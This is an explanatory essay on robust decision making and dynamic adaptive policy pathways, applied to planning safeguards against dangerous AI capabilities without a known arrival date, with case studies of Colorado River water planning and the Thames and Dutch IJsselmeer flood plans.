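# Robust decision making and adaptive pathways for dangerous AI capabilities that cannot be dated

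## Planning for an event that cannot be dated

Robust decision making and dynamic adaptive policy pathways are two methods for planning when nobody can confidently predict the future. Analysts developed them mostly for rivers, coasts and military forces. In robust decision making, analysts test a plan against many simulated futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and revise it. In dynamic adaptive policy pathways, they draw up several sequences of actions, along with the observations that would prompt a switch from one action to the next. Neither method requires a date for the feared event, which is the main reason people who worry about dangerous AI have begun to borrow from them.

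A company that trains large language models, or a government that oversees such companies, has to prepare for a model that gives an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon. The company must build filters and test them against people who try to bypass them, firms that sell synthetic DNA must start checking who orders what, and a legislature may have to compel those firms. If planners knew when such a model would arrive, they could schedule this work to be ready in time, but they don't. If the work begins too late, the public gets the capability before the protections are in place. If it begins many years too early, legitimate biologists put up with refusals and firms pay for checks that bring little benefit.

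### How far apart the forecasts are

The AI Futures Project, a small research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has published some of the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this as an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. They also estimated a 35 to 65% chance that an AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

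In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting other things) about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

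Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, fall in between. Its estimates for "weak" and "strong" versions of AGI have moved from about fifty years away to about five, counting from 2025, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the policy research organisation RAND.

Some of this spread comes from differences in the questions. The panel answered before the evidence that moved the AI Futures group appeared, and it had to forecast when its own members would agree that the capability had arrived, which could be some time after it did. The AI Futures forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That is a large assumption, since in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) the panel gave even odds that the US, the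 UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of some AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Still, an AI that can do all white-collar work and an AI that beats nearly all professionals at desk jobs are close to the same thing. The AI Futures group gives it roughly even odds within fourteen months, and the panel gives it a one-in-four chance by 2039.

The forecasts also keep changing. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published the findings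 of four researchers who had spent eleven weeks inside the AI developer Anthropic. They estimated that progress there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because AI models were helping. They would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

Lifland and colleagues calculated from these figures that AI's help alone had sped progress up 1.7 times. Under the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They kept using the model but included only the runs that matched the new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Their simpler extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028. A model that has just missed so badly is weak evidence for any particular month, and they admit that they could not determine why it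 went wrong.

Outsiders cannot check the evidence either. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important part, saying it could help competitors. Naam takes the opposite view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, he argues that the real research tasks AI systems can handle are far shorter than the fast forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. He has little or nothing from Anthropic, which has not published comparable data. The two sides are therefore largely looking at different companies, and may both be right about the companies they are looking at.

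The record on biological weapons gives planners no rule for correcting forecasters' usual error, such as moving every date forward a few years. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, researchers asked 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters when an AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most said after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's model o3 had already matched a top team by April 2025.

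Forecasters made the opposite error about a trial by the nonprofit Active Site, which gave 153 novices eight weeks to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a common laboratory virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 77 forecasters made beforehand. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate predictions.

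Forecasters may underrate how soon models will pass tests and overrate what passing means for laboratory work, though two cases cannot establish this. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, so it does not show what later ones can do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, offers some support. He scored eighteen months of predictions, including his own, and found that most were too slow. He had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Most forecasters were right, however, to expect little effect on employment or national income by now.

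### What makes uncertainty deep

An insurer can estimate from decades of claims roughly how many houses will burn down next year, but not which ones. Its competitors have similar records and arrive at similar rates. This is ordinary risk, in which the outcome is uncertain but the parties agree on the probabilities and can set a premium.

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes (Walker, *Adapt or Perish*, 2015). All three apply to AI. Forecasters use different models of what drives progress. Lifland and colleagues model a loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, while Naam extrapolates from the jobs that companies can in practice hand over to AI. Forecasts as far apart as 2027 and 2050 show disagreement about the probabilities. Two people who accept the same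 forecast may still want different policies because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a government official and a venture capitalist weigh security against innovation differently.

Walker divides uncertainty into four levels. At the lowest, people admit that they are not certain but do not measure by how much. At the second, statistics can describe the uncertainty. At the third, people can list plausible futures but not attach probabilities to them, and at the highest, "we know only that we do not know". He calls only the highest level "deep", although his definition of the term seems to fit the third equally well. Dangerous AI capabilities fall into both levels. People can list the dangers they expect, such as help with pathogens or with breaking into computer networks, but not those that nobody has thought of.

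Planners need conditional forecasts, such as how far the risk would fall if DNA firms had to screen their orders. Forecasting may soon improve, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and specialists expect gradual improvement from there. Anybody can put a probability on anything, but Sarma and colleagues stress that hardly any human forecasts of AGI have come due, so nobody knows whose probabilities to trust.

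### Forecasting first, or watching and responding

Most planners predict the most likely future and pick the best action for it, an approach analysts call predict-then-act. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that under deep uncertainty this approach can lead to poor decisions and undermine trust in experts, because experts and officials are sure to be surprised.

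The alternative is to monitor and adapt. A driver who needs winter tyres before the first snow could follow predict-then-act by reading the seasonal outlook and booking the garage for 1 December. If she monitors and adapts instead, she watches the morning temperature and rings the garage once it has stayed below 7°C for several days. Temperature is a signpost, a quantity a planner monitors to see whether the current plan is still adequate. The 7°C mark is a trigger, the value of the signpost at which she acts on a decision she made in advance. If the garage needs a week to fit her in, that week is the lead time, the time it takes to put a response in place after deciding on it.

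The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that the signpost reaches its trigger at time *s*, that the danger arrives at time *d*, and that the response has lead time *L*. The response is ready in time if

*s* + *L* ≤ *d*, or equivalently *d* − *s* ≥ *L*.

The date *d* matters only through the interval *d* − *s*. The driver can be wrong about the first snow by two months and still be safe if at least a week of cold comes before it. She still has to predict how much warning the cold will give, but that is a narrower prediction than a date, and she can check it against past winters. The method fails if a storm comes straight after mild weather, or if every driver in town calls the garage on the same morning and the wait grows from one week to three.

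Both of those failures are possible with AI, because there are no past cases to consult and rapid progress shortens the interval. The Forecasting Research Institute's panellists disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was, but agreed in their written reasons that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

### Robust plans and adaptive plans

The driver could also fit all-season tyres and leave them on, accepting slightly worse grip in July and January so that she is never badly unprepared. This plan is robust because it does tolerably well in most futures, without anyone having to recognise which one has arrived. An adaptive plan changes when a sign appears. Walker calls these two approaches static and dynamic robustness. He lists two other responses to deep uncertainty: resistance, which means preparing for the worst case, usually at great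 cost, and resilience, which means accepting the damage and recovering quickly. Resilience is of little help against an engineered epidemic, because the aim is to avoid the damage.

Walker thinks static robust plans suit cases where planners can list the plausible futures, and adaptive plans suit cases where they cannot. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues for robust plans in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thinks a superhuman AI researcher is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when no such researcher arrives in 2027.

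Some measures against biological misuse nearly pass both tests. In the institute's biosecurity study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. With safeguards against tricking the models and a law requiring DNA firms to screen customers and orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%. The same experts got the timing of the virology test result wrong, so their exact figures deserve little weight. But screening orders for dangerous sequences would also hinder an attacker who never used AI, which makes it worth having whenever dangerous AI capabilities arrive.

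Real plans combine the two approaches. In Walker's method, dynamic adaptive planning, planners start with their goals and constraints and draft a basic plan, along with the conditions it needs to succeed. They then ask how it could fail. They act immediately against likely failures, hedge against uncertain ones, and try where they can to shape outside events in the plan's favour. These steps make the plan robust. To make it adaptive as well, they choose signposts and triggers for the remaining weaknesses and prepare the responses in advance. This preparation includes studies, engineering design, and political and financial groundwork, and it shortens *L*. If monitoring shows that the goals are no longer achievable, or if the goals change, they reassess the whole plan.

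For biological misuse, the signpost might be the share of novices who succeed in a trial like Active Site's. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of that trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. The forecasters raised their median estimate of the yearly risk of a major outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%. But an eight-week trial is slow when developers release new models every few months.

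AI developers use "safeguard" to mean a measure that keeps a capable AI system from causing harm, such as refusals, misuse filters, restricted access or protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Developers publish their thresholds and the corresponding safeguards in a frontier safety framework. *AI and Biological Risk* summarises an earlier wording of two such frameworks, in which the lower threshold was substantial help to novices in making or obtaining dangerous weapons, and the higher one was substantial help to experts in developing new threats.

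A threshold resembles a trigger, but crossing it means the danger has already arrived. The driver prepares when the weather turns cold, before it snows. A developer who begins work on safeguards only when a model can give novices substantial help has no lead time.

### Where the methods came from

The methods developed at RAND and in the Netherlands. In the early 1990s, James Dewar and colleagues at RAND devised assumption-based planning for the US Army, a procedure for finding the assumptions a plan depends on and asking which of them could fail. In 1993 Steven Bankes, also at RAND, set out exploratory modelling, in which analysts run a model many times under different assumptions to see how the conclusions change, without claiming to predict the future. Robert Lempert, Michael Schlesinger and Bankes applied similar ideas to climate policy in 1996, and in 2003 Lempert, Steven Popper and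 Bankes published *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a book-length case for the approach. Walker and two colleagues outlined adaptive policies in 2001. In the Netherlands, meanwhile, water researchers including Jaap Kwadijk and Marjolijn Haasnoot were asking how far the sea could rise before existing defences became inadequate, and what the country could do next at each such point. A 2013 review by Walker, Haasnoot and Jan Kwakkel, *Adapt or Perish: A Review of Planning Approaches for Adaptation under Deep Uncertainty*, compared the two lines of work. The field's handbook, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty: From Theory to Practice*, edited by Vincent Marchau, Walker, Pieter Bloemen and Popper, was published in 2019.

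## Robust decision making and the Colorado River

Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the goal of robust decision making (RDM) as managing uncertainty through the choice of action instead of relying on science to remove it. One of the most extensive uses of RDM was a study of the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people and more than 4.5 million acres of farmland in the south-western United States.

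The states along the Colorado River and Mexico hold rights to more water than the river reliably carries. A 1922 compact gives 7.5 million acre-feet a year to four upstream states and the same amount to three downstream states, and a 1944 treaty gives Mexico another 1.5 million. (An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot, and is about 1,230 cubic metres.) For decades the river system still met demand, because reservoirs such as Lake Powell and Lake Mead stored a great deal of water and the upstream states did not yet use their full share.

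In January 2010 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the big dams, and the seven states began to examine whether this could continue until 2060. They published the results as the *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012). The Bureau had hired RAND to try out RDM on the river, and then adopted the method for the study. RAND's analysts looked for the system's weaknesses and compared packages of remedies, work that Groves, Fischbach and colleagues described in a separate report.

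### Setting up the problem

Analysts who use RDM first sort the problem under four letters, XLRM.

| | What it covers | In the Colorado study |
|---|---|---|
| X | Uncertainties outside the planners' control | River flow, demand for water, rules for running Lakes Powell and Mead after 2026 |
| L | Levers the planners can pull | Conservation in cities and on farms, reuse of wastewater, desalination |
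| R | Relationships that link actions and conditions to results | A computer simulation of the river, its reservoirs and its users |
| M | Measures of success | Water deliveries, electricity, salinity, flood control, recreation, wildlife |

For X, the uncertain factors, the team put together 1,959 possible sequences of river flow. Of these, 103 came from the record of the past century, 1,244 from reconstructions of the river's flow over nearly 1,250 years, and 112 from climate models. The other 500 combined the long record's pattern of wet and dry spells with modern flow volumes. The team also used six scenarios of demand, from slow to rapid growth, and two sets of reservoir rules, because the existing rules were due to expire in 2026. Each combination of flow, demand and rules was one future, for a total of 1,959 × 6 × 2 = 23,508.

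For R, the agency already had a simulator that models the system month by month, including 12 reservoirs and more than 400 water users. Nobody has a comparable simulator of how AI capabilities develop, though researchers have since tried RDM's tools on AI policies.

States, tribes and conservation groups helped choose about 100 measures, which the team condensed into 30 indicators, each with a level that counted as failure. For Lake Mead, failure meant a surface below 1,000 feet above sea level in any month, because that was the lowest level at which southern Nevada's water authority could pump from its lower intake. The limits for boating and wildlife were harder to set, so the team ran the simulator with constant demand and historical flows, and counted a large enough departure from those results as failure. Someone who cares mostly about fish and someone who cares mostly about electricity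 could use the same runs without first agreeing on which matters more.

### Running the plan through the futures

The team first simulated the existing way of managing the river, with no new measures, in all 23,508 futures. This is exploratory modelling, so they did not treat any single run as a forecast.

Lake Mead fell below 1,000 feet at least once between 2012 and 2026 in 13% of the runs, and at least once between 2041 and 2060 in 40%. The upstream states have to let 75 million acre-feet pass downstream over any ten years. They fell short in 2% of the runs in the first period and 16% in the second.

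Climate change was only part of the problem, because growing demand also made the system less reliable in runs that used only historical flows. After 2041, the downstream states' demand for water beyond their basic entitlement exceeded the acceptable limit in every run. Flood control improved because emptier reservoirs can hold more floodwater.

### Finding what the failures have in common

In scenario discovery, analysts search the runs for a simple combination of conditions that separates the plan's failures from its successes. A manager can then watch for those conditions, which a failure rate of, say, 40% would not identify.

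A common tool for this is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. Each run is a point in a space with one axis for each uncertainty, such as average flow or growth in demand. The algorithm starts with a box that contains all the points. It tries shaving a thin slice, often about 5% of the points, off each side of the box in turn, and keeps the cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures inside. Then it repeats the process on the smaller box. It is "patient" because the slices are thin, so one poor cut does little harm. The analyst ends up with a series of shrinking boxes and chooses one, using two numbers:

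coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all futures inside the box

Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures. A box with 250 futures, 160 of them failures, has coverage of 80% and density of 64%. If the algorithm cuts it down to 150 futures, 135 of them failures, density rises to 90% but coverage falls to 68%. The smaller box gives fewer false alarms but misses nearly a third of the failures. Analysts also prefer a box with few conditions, because people have to remember and monitor them.

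Lake Mead was in danger only when the Colorado's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged below 13 million. The upstream states' deliveries were in danger only under harsher conditions, a long-term average below 14 million and a drought average below 11 million. The historical record already included flows low enough to endanger Lake Mead, but flows low enough to endanger the upstream deliveries appeared only in projections of a declining river.

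The analysts also found that Lake Mead's problem arose only in climate projections that were at least 2°F (about 1°C) warmer than the past and had precipitation below 105% of the historical average. In a warmer basin, the lake could therefore fall too low even with slightly more rain and snow than before. Managers can measure flow and drought every year and use them as signposts.

### Comparing the plans

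The states and other interested groups put together four portfolios of remedies. Portfolio B favoured reliable supply, and Portfolio C favoured the environment. Portfolio A contained every measure in B or C, including some that certain parties found unacceptable, and Portfolio D contained only the measures that B and C had in common.

In the simulator, the timing of a portfolio's measures depended on the state of the river. Each year a simulated manager checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the river's flow over the previous five years. If these fell below their triggers, the manager started the next measure on a list that the team had ordered by water yield per dollar. In futures with a declining river, Lake Mead was critically low in the fewest years under portfolios A and B, which cost $5.5–7.5 billion a year. C cost less, at $4.75–5.25 billion a year, but protected the lake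 less well. D limited both the cost and how much the managers could do.

To choose among plans like these, RDM analysts commonly use regret or satisficing. Regret is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan would have done there. If *V*(*p*, *f*) is the result of plan *p* in future *f*, then

regret(*p*, *f*) = max over all plans *q* of *V*(*q*, *f*) − *V*(*p*, *f*).

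Satisficing, a word from the economist Herbert Simon, means looking for a result that is good enough. The measure is the share of the *N* futures in which the plan reaches its target *T*:

satisficing(*p*) = (number of futures *f* in which *V*(*p*, *f*) ≥ *T*) ÷ *N*.

They can rank the same plans differently. In the invented example below, each score is the benefit of the water supplied minus its cost, and the target is 70.

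| Plan | Wet future | Middling future | Dry future | Largest regret | Futures that meet the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 72 | 30 | 40 | 2 of 3 |
| Build everything now | 70 | 70 | 70 | 30 | 3 of 3 |
| Build when the lake falls | 90 | 85 | 65 | 10 | 2 of 3 |

Building when the lake falls has by far the smallest regret, but it falls five points short of the target of 70 in the dry future, so building everything now does better on satisficing. The shortfall matters very little if the negotiators chose 70 because it was a round number, but it matters a great deal if a city runs out of water below that level.

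Evan Bloom, one of the RAND analysts, extended the Colorado work in 2015 by varying the triggers. With earlier triggers, the basin missed its objectives in fewer futures, but the range of possible costs grew. Current management did very badly in dry futures, and building everything at once wasted money in wet ones. The adaptive plans were more balanced, but no trigger setting was best in every future.

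### What the analysts recommended

Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012), in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges*, name conservation in cities and on farms and the desalination of groundwater as measures that helped consistently. They describe seawater desalination, watershed management and groundwater banking (storing water underground for dry years) as options for futures that need more investment. The basin could therefore start on conservation without knowing which future was coming, and hold those options in reserve.

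RDM analysts then add the improved plan, include futures that might break it, and run the process again. Bloom turned the result into a sequence of decisions. If the river stayed below its historical flow and had a severe drought, the basin would need an extra 2.1 million acre-feet a year by 2030, from new supply or lower demand. Managers would review the evidence in 2030, and if the river seemed to be in severe decline, they would need more than 3.6 million acre-feet a year during the following decade. Bloom intended the thresholds to prompt a formal review rather than automatic action.

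He also found that the listed measures would often not be enough. Once planners put the chance of a severely declining river at about 30%, the basin would probably need bigger changes, such as new ways of pricing and trading water.

### Whether counting futures assigns them probabilities

RDM's developers offer it to people who cannot agree on probabilities. In *Tough enough?*, a philosophical assessment of the method, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) suspect that analysts implicitly reintroduce probabilities when they count possible futures.

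The arithmetic supports them. If a plan scores 1 for every future in which it meets its target and 0 for every other future, building when the lake falls averages (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3, or two thirds. That is also its expected value if all three futures are equally likely and only meeting the target matters. The operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta pointed out the same equivalence in 1972 for an early measure of robustness.

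The choice of weights made a difference in the Colorado River study. Nearly two thirds of the 23,508 futures used the long reconstructed record and fewer than 6% used climate models, because the team had more sequences from the record than from the models. When they summarised the failures, they resampled the runs so that each of the four sources of flow counted equally, which raised the weight of the climate models to 25%.

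Under the historical and the reconstructed flows, only about 1% of runs had a shortfall in upstream deliveries by 2060. Depending on demand, the figure was 2–8% under the mixed flows and 17–25% under the climate models. Using rough midpoints, weighting the four sources equally gives an overall figure of 7%, while weighting all the runs equally gives about 3%, a difference due only to the weights.

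The Bureau of Reclamation warned that its summaries "should not be interpreted as probabilistic estimates" and offered them for comparing strategies. But a comparison based on the share of futures also depends on how those futures are weighted.

Lempert and colleagues had a partial answer well before Mogensen and Thorstad wrote. In 2006 they said that RDM "does not determine the best strategy" and that its purpose is to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision makers. This is a good defence of scenario discovery. If the analysts had run twice as many wet futures, the percentages would have changed, but a river that averages 14.5 million acre-feet with a long, deep drought would still endanger Lake Mead. The defence does not help someone who simply picks the plan with the highest share of successes, because she has treated the futures in her sample as equally likely, even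 if she says she has not used probabilities.

Planners can also introduce explicit probabilities at the end of the analysis. If the wet and middling futures in the invented example are equally likely, the chance of the dry future must exceed 78% for building everything now to have a higher average score than building when the lake falls. The planners only have to agree on whether the chance is above or below 78%. Bloom's 30% is a threshold of the same kind. David Robalino and Lempert did something similar in 2000, when they compared carbon taxes with subsidies for cleaner technology across 1,611 futures. Combining the two was preferable when serious climate damage and departures from textbook economics were both at least moderately likely.

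### Why not go with the best guess?

The philosopher John Broome recommends a simpler approach to climate policy: governments should estimate the probabilities as well as they can, even though he accepts that the evidence does not settle them, and choose the policy with the highest expected value. Lempert and colleagues would agree with this approach if the risks were well understood.

Their objection, as Mogensen and Thorstad reconstruct it, is that a policy can be best on a government's preferred estimate and disastrous on another that fits the evidence equally well. The objection also applies to some rules that don't rely on a single estimate. One permits any policy that is best on at least one reasonable estimate, however badly it does on the rest. Another judges each policy only by the estimate on which it does worst, ignoring the moderate ones.

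Mogensen and Thorstad find this intuition appealing but hard to state without contradiction. To object that a policy does badly on most of the reasonable estimates, one has to say what "most" means, and that seems to require a probability for each estimate. But if someone thinks the chance of a dry future is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, she ought to think the chance is 30%, which is a single estimate again.

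People who believe that vague evidence justifies a vague opinion can answer the charge that RDM smuggles in probabilities. They hold that none of the probability estimates is the true one, so it makes no sense to ask how probable each is, and counting them doesn't assign them probabilities. But RDM's developers often write that the probabilities are unknown, as though there were correct ones. Analysts who count futures, as the Colorado team did, can't give this answer, because exactly one of the futures will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad think the charge is harder to evade in that case, and they seem to be right.

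The dispute leaves RDM with a weaker justification than its developers sometimes suggest. Counting the scenarios in which a plan succeeds is a crude form of expected value, not an alternative to it, because it gives every scenario the same probability and scores each outcome only as pass or fail. RDM is still useful for showing people where a plan fails before they argue about how likely that failure is, and Broome's planner could use the same information to make better estimates.

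### Regret or a fixed target

Simon recommended satisficing to people who look at options one at a time and cannot search forever. That reason hardly applies when planners can already compare the plans side by side. A loose version of satisficing would even let a planner choose a plan that does worse than another in every future, as long as it meets the target in enough of them. Mogensen and Thorstad offer a simple fix: treat the target as a minimum requirement, and use other criteria to choose among the plans that meet it.

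They find a better argument for satisficing in the theory of voting, treating each reasonable estimate of the probabilities as a voter. Suppose that 60% of the voters favour a mix of carbon tax and subsidies, and 40% favour the tax alone. If each votes for its favourite policy, the mix wins. But if there are two versions of the mix, one with a larger subsidy, the 60% may split evenly between them, and the tax then wins with 40%. Satisficing avoids this because it resembles approval voting, in which voters can support every option they find acceptable. This matters because anyone can divide one policy into many slightly different versions.

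Regret is vulnerable to a similar effect. If we add a fourth plan to the invented example, rationing water immediately, it might score 60 in the wet future, 60 in the middling one and 100 in the dry one. Its largest regret is 40, so a planner minimizing the largest regret would not choose it. But it raises the best result in the dry future from 70 to 100, so building when the lake falls now has a largest regret of 35 instead of 10. Building everything now still has a largest regret of 30, which makes it the better plan by this measure. The number of futures in which each original plan meets the target does not change.

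RDM's developers prefer to judge plans by regret because officials want choices that will not look foolish later beside the alternatives. That wish is understandable but a poor guide to catastrophes. If an engineered epidemic kills millions and no available plan would have prevented it, every plan has zero regret in that future. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore favour a fixed threshold for global catastrophic risks, though they concede that some other voting method, with no threshold, might be better. Someone also has to choose the threshold, which was easier for a water intake than for the health of a river.

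### The river since 2012

Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that only evidence could show whether RDM leads to better decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the method is too young to have a track record, because its plans cover decades that are mostly still to come. Lempert (2019) says in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that the method's effects still need more extensive evaluation.

By 2015 the Colorado River basin had begun to develop the low-regret measures from the study. The drought continued, and by the end of the 2010s the basin's situation resembled one of the failure conditions that Bloom had described, with flow below the historical average and a severe drought. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) cites the drought's unexpected severity and length as one reason the basin needs planning methods of this kind.

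In December 2025, a group of leading scientists from around the basin warned that reservoir storage was close to depletion, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). The states were still struggling to agree on the river's future.

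## Adaptive pathways in the Thames and Rhine flood plans

Bloom's sequence of decisions for the Colorado River made the basin's next investments depend on what managers would have observed by 2030. Planners who use dynamic adaptive policy pathways (DAPP), a Dutch method, build the whole plan this way, starting from how much change each action can cope with. British planners arrived at a very similar method for London.

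London relies on 330 kilometres of river walls and embankments and on the Thames Barrier, a line of movable gates across the river in the east of the city. The Environment Agency, a public body, closes the gates when it expects a tide high enough to spill over the walls upstream. The defences protect 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion, according to the agency's monitoring review *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). Engineers designed the system to give its intended protection until 2030. The agency began planning for the rest of the century in 2003 and published its plan in 2012, without knowing how fast the sea would rise.

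### When an action stops working

Reeder and Ranger explain in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?* that the Thames team began with the defences and asked how far the water could rise before each one stopped working. Predict-then-act planners would have started from a climate projection instead.

Each defence has an adaptation tipping point, the condition at which it no longer meets its objective. The Thames Barrier's objective is to hold back a storm tide that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in any year. The barrier reaches its tipping point once the sea has risen so far that such a tide would get past it, even if the gates still work perfectly and the river has not changed dramatically.

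The team identified four such thresholds. The existing walls would reach their limit, the barrier would fall below the one-in-a-thousand standard, and later even an improved barrier would be inadequate, once the sea had risen more than about 2.3 metres. The fourth threshold is a rise of about five metres, when engineers would struggle to protect London in its current form and people might have to leave parts of it. In the worst case London would need a barrage, which shuts out the tide permanently.

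The team first estimated the worst case for extreme water levels in 2100 at 4.2 metres above the level at the time. Modelling later reduced this to 2.7 metres, with a most likely rise of 0.9 metres. A revision that large would have disrupted a plan built around a single forecast, but the team's near-term recommendations stayed the same because the existing defences could be made to last longer under any of the projections, and the choice between a better barrier and a barrage could wait.

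### A map of possible routes

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) tested the full method on the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake behind a sea dam. The lake stores fresh water from the Rhine and supplies much of the country in dry periods. The paper defined success as a century without floods, with water shortages no more than about once in ten years and no harm to nature. It then listed possible actions and estimated when each would reach its tipping point, which it called the action's sell-by date.

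| Action | Sell-by date |
|---|---|
| Manage the lake's level more flexibly | 2030–2040 |
| Raise the lake slightly in spring (to +0.1 m), with existing infrastructure | 2050–2060 |
| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding regions | 2050–2070 |
| Raise the lake further in spring (to +0.6 m) and adapt the infrastructure | 2070–2090 |
| Raise the lake a great deal in spring (to +1.1 m) and adapt the infrastructure | After 2100 |
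| Switch to crops that tolerate drought or salt | After 2100 |

The analysts drew the actions as a diagram that resembles a metro map. Each action is a coloured line running from left to right, and the line ends at a terminal where the action reaches its tipping point. Transfer stations before the terminal show where planners can change to another line, though they cannot travel back. Every complete route across the map meets the objective, but the routes differ in cost and side effects, which the analysts show on a separate scorecard.

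The researchers then removed routes that made little sense, such as building the largest works first, since these may prove unnecessary and the government can still build them later. To choose among the remaining routes, they imagined three kinds of decision maker. One trusted the government to control the water, another cared most about nature and fairness, and the third preferred markets and new technology. Their preferred routes differed later on, but all three could agree to start by using water more efficiently. After that, the country might raise the lake's level slightly, and later choose between raising it further and changing crops.

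A DAPP plan therefore has to set out what to do now, including steps that keep later choices possible. The Dutch might eventually need to store water in the lake at a level of up to 1.5 metres, but not before about 2080. If people build houses on the shore in the meantime, raising the lake could become impossible. Haasnoot and colleagues suggested planning rules to limit such building and public research into crops that tolerate drought or salt.

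The study shows how to apply the method, but it is weak evidence for any particular date. The researchers had no model of the delta fast enough to simulate many futures, so they relied on expert judgement and earlier studies. They first estimated that current policy would be adequate for about 30 years. Newer model results suggested about 50 years, because the original dates corresponded to a much stricter target of one shortage in a hundred years. Haasnoot and colleagues say officials sometimes keep their target vague, and those who do therefore cannot know where the tipping point is.

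### Sea level on the axis

Dating a tipping point requires assuming a rate of change. If an action copes with a further rise *H*, and the sea rises at a steady rate *r*, the action lasts *H* ÷ *r* years. Suppose higher walls cope with another 50 centimetres and a stronger barrier with another 100. At 5 millimetres a year, the walls last 100 years and the barrier lasts 200. At 10 millimetres a year, they last 50 and 100 years. The faster rise brings both dates forward, but the walls still reach their limit first.

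Planners can therefore draw the map once, with sea level on the horizontal axis and a row of dates for each scenario underneath. When the projections change, planners replace only the dates. This appealed to the Dutch government, which had to revise its existing plans when new national climate scenarios came out in 2006.

The Thames plan works in a similar way. In *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the Environment Agency commits to wall heights but warns that the deadlines may move. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the deadlines that have moved so far.

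| Step | Why it becomes necessary | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise some walls downstream of the barrier by 30–60 cm | They would fall below the standard for storm tides | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise some walls upstream by about 50 cm | Ordinary high tides would force the barrier to close too often | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | Design, approval and construction take decades | 2050 | 2040 |
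| Have the upgraded or new barrier working, and raise the downstream walls by another 100–150 cm | The barrier and walls would fall below the standard for storm tides | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise some upstream walls by another 50 cm | Ordinary high tides would again force too many closures | 2100 | 2090 |

The height of the upstream walls determines how often the barrier has to close, because the agency can let more high tides through when the walls are higher. Frequent closures leave engineers less time for maintenance and get in the way of ships, so the agency has set a limit of 50 a year on average.

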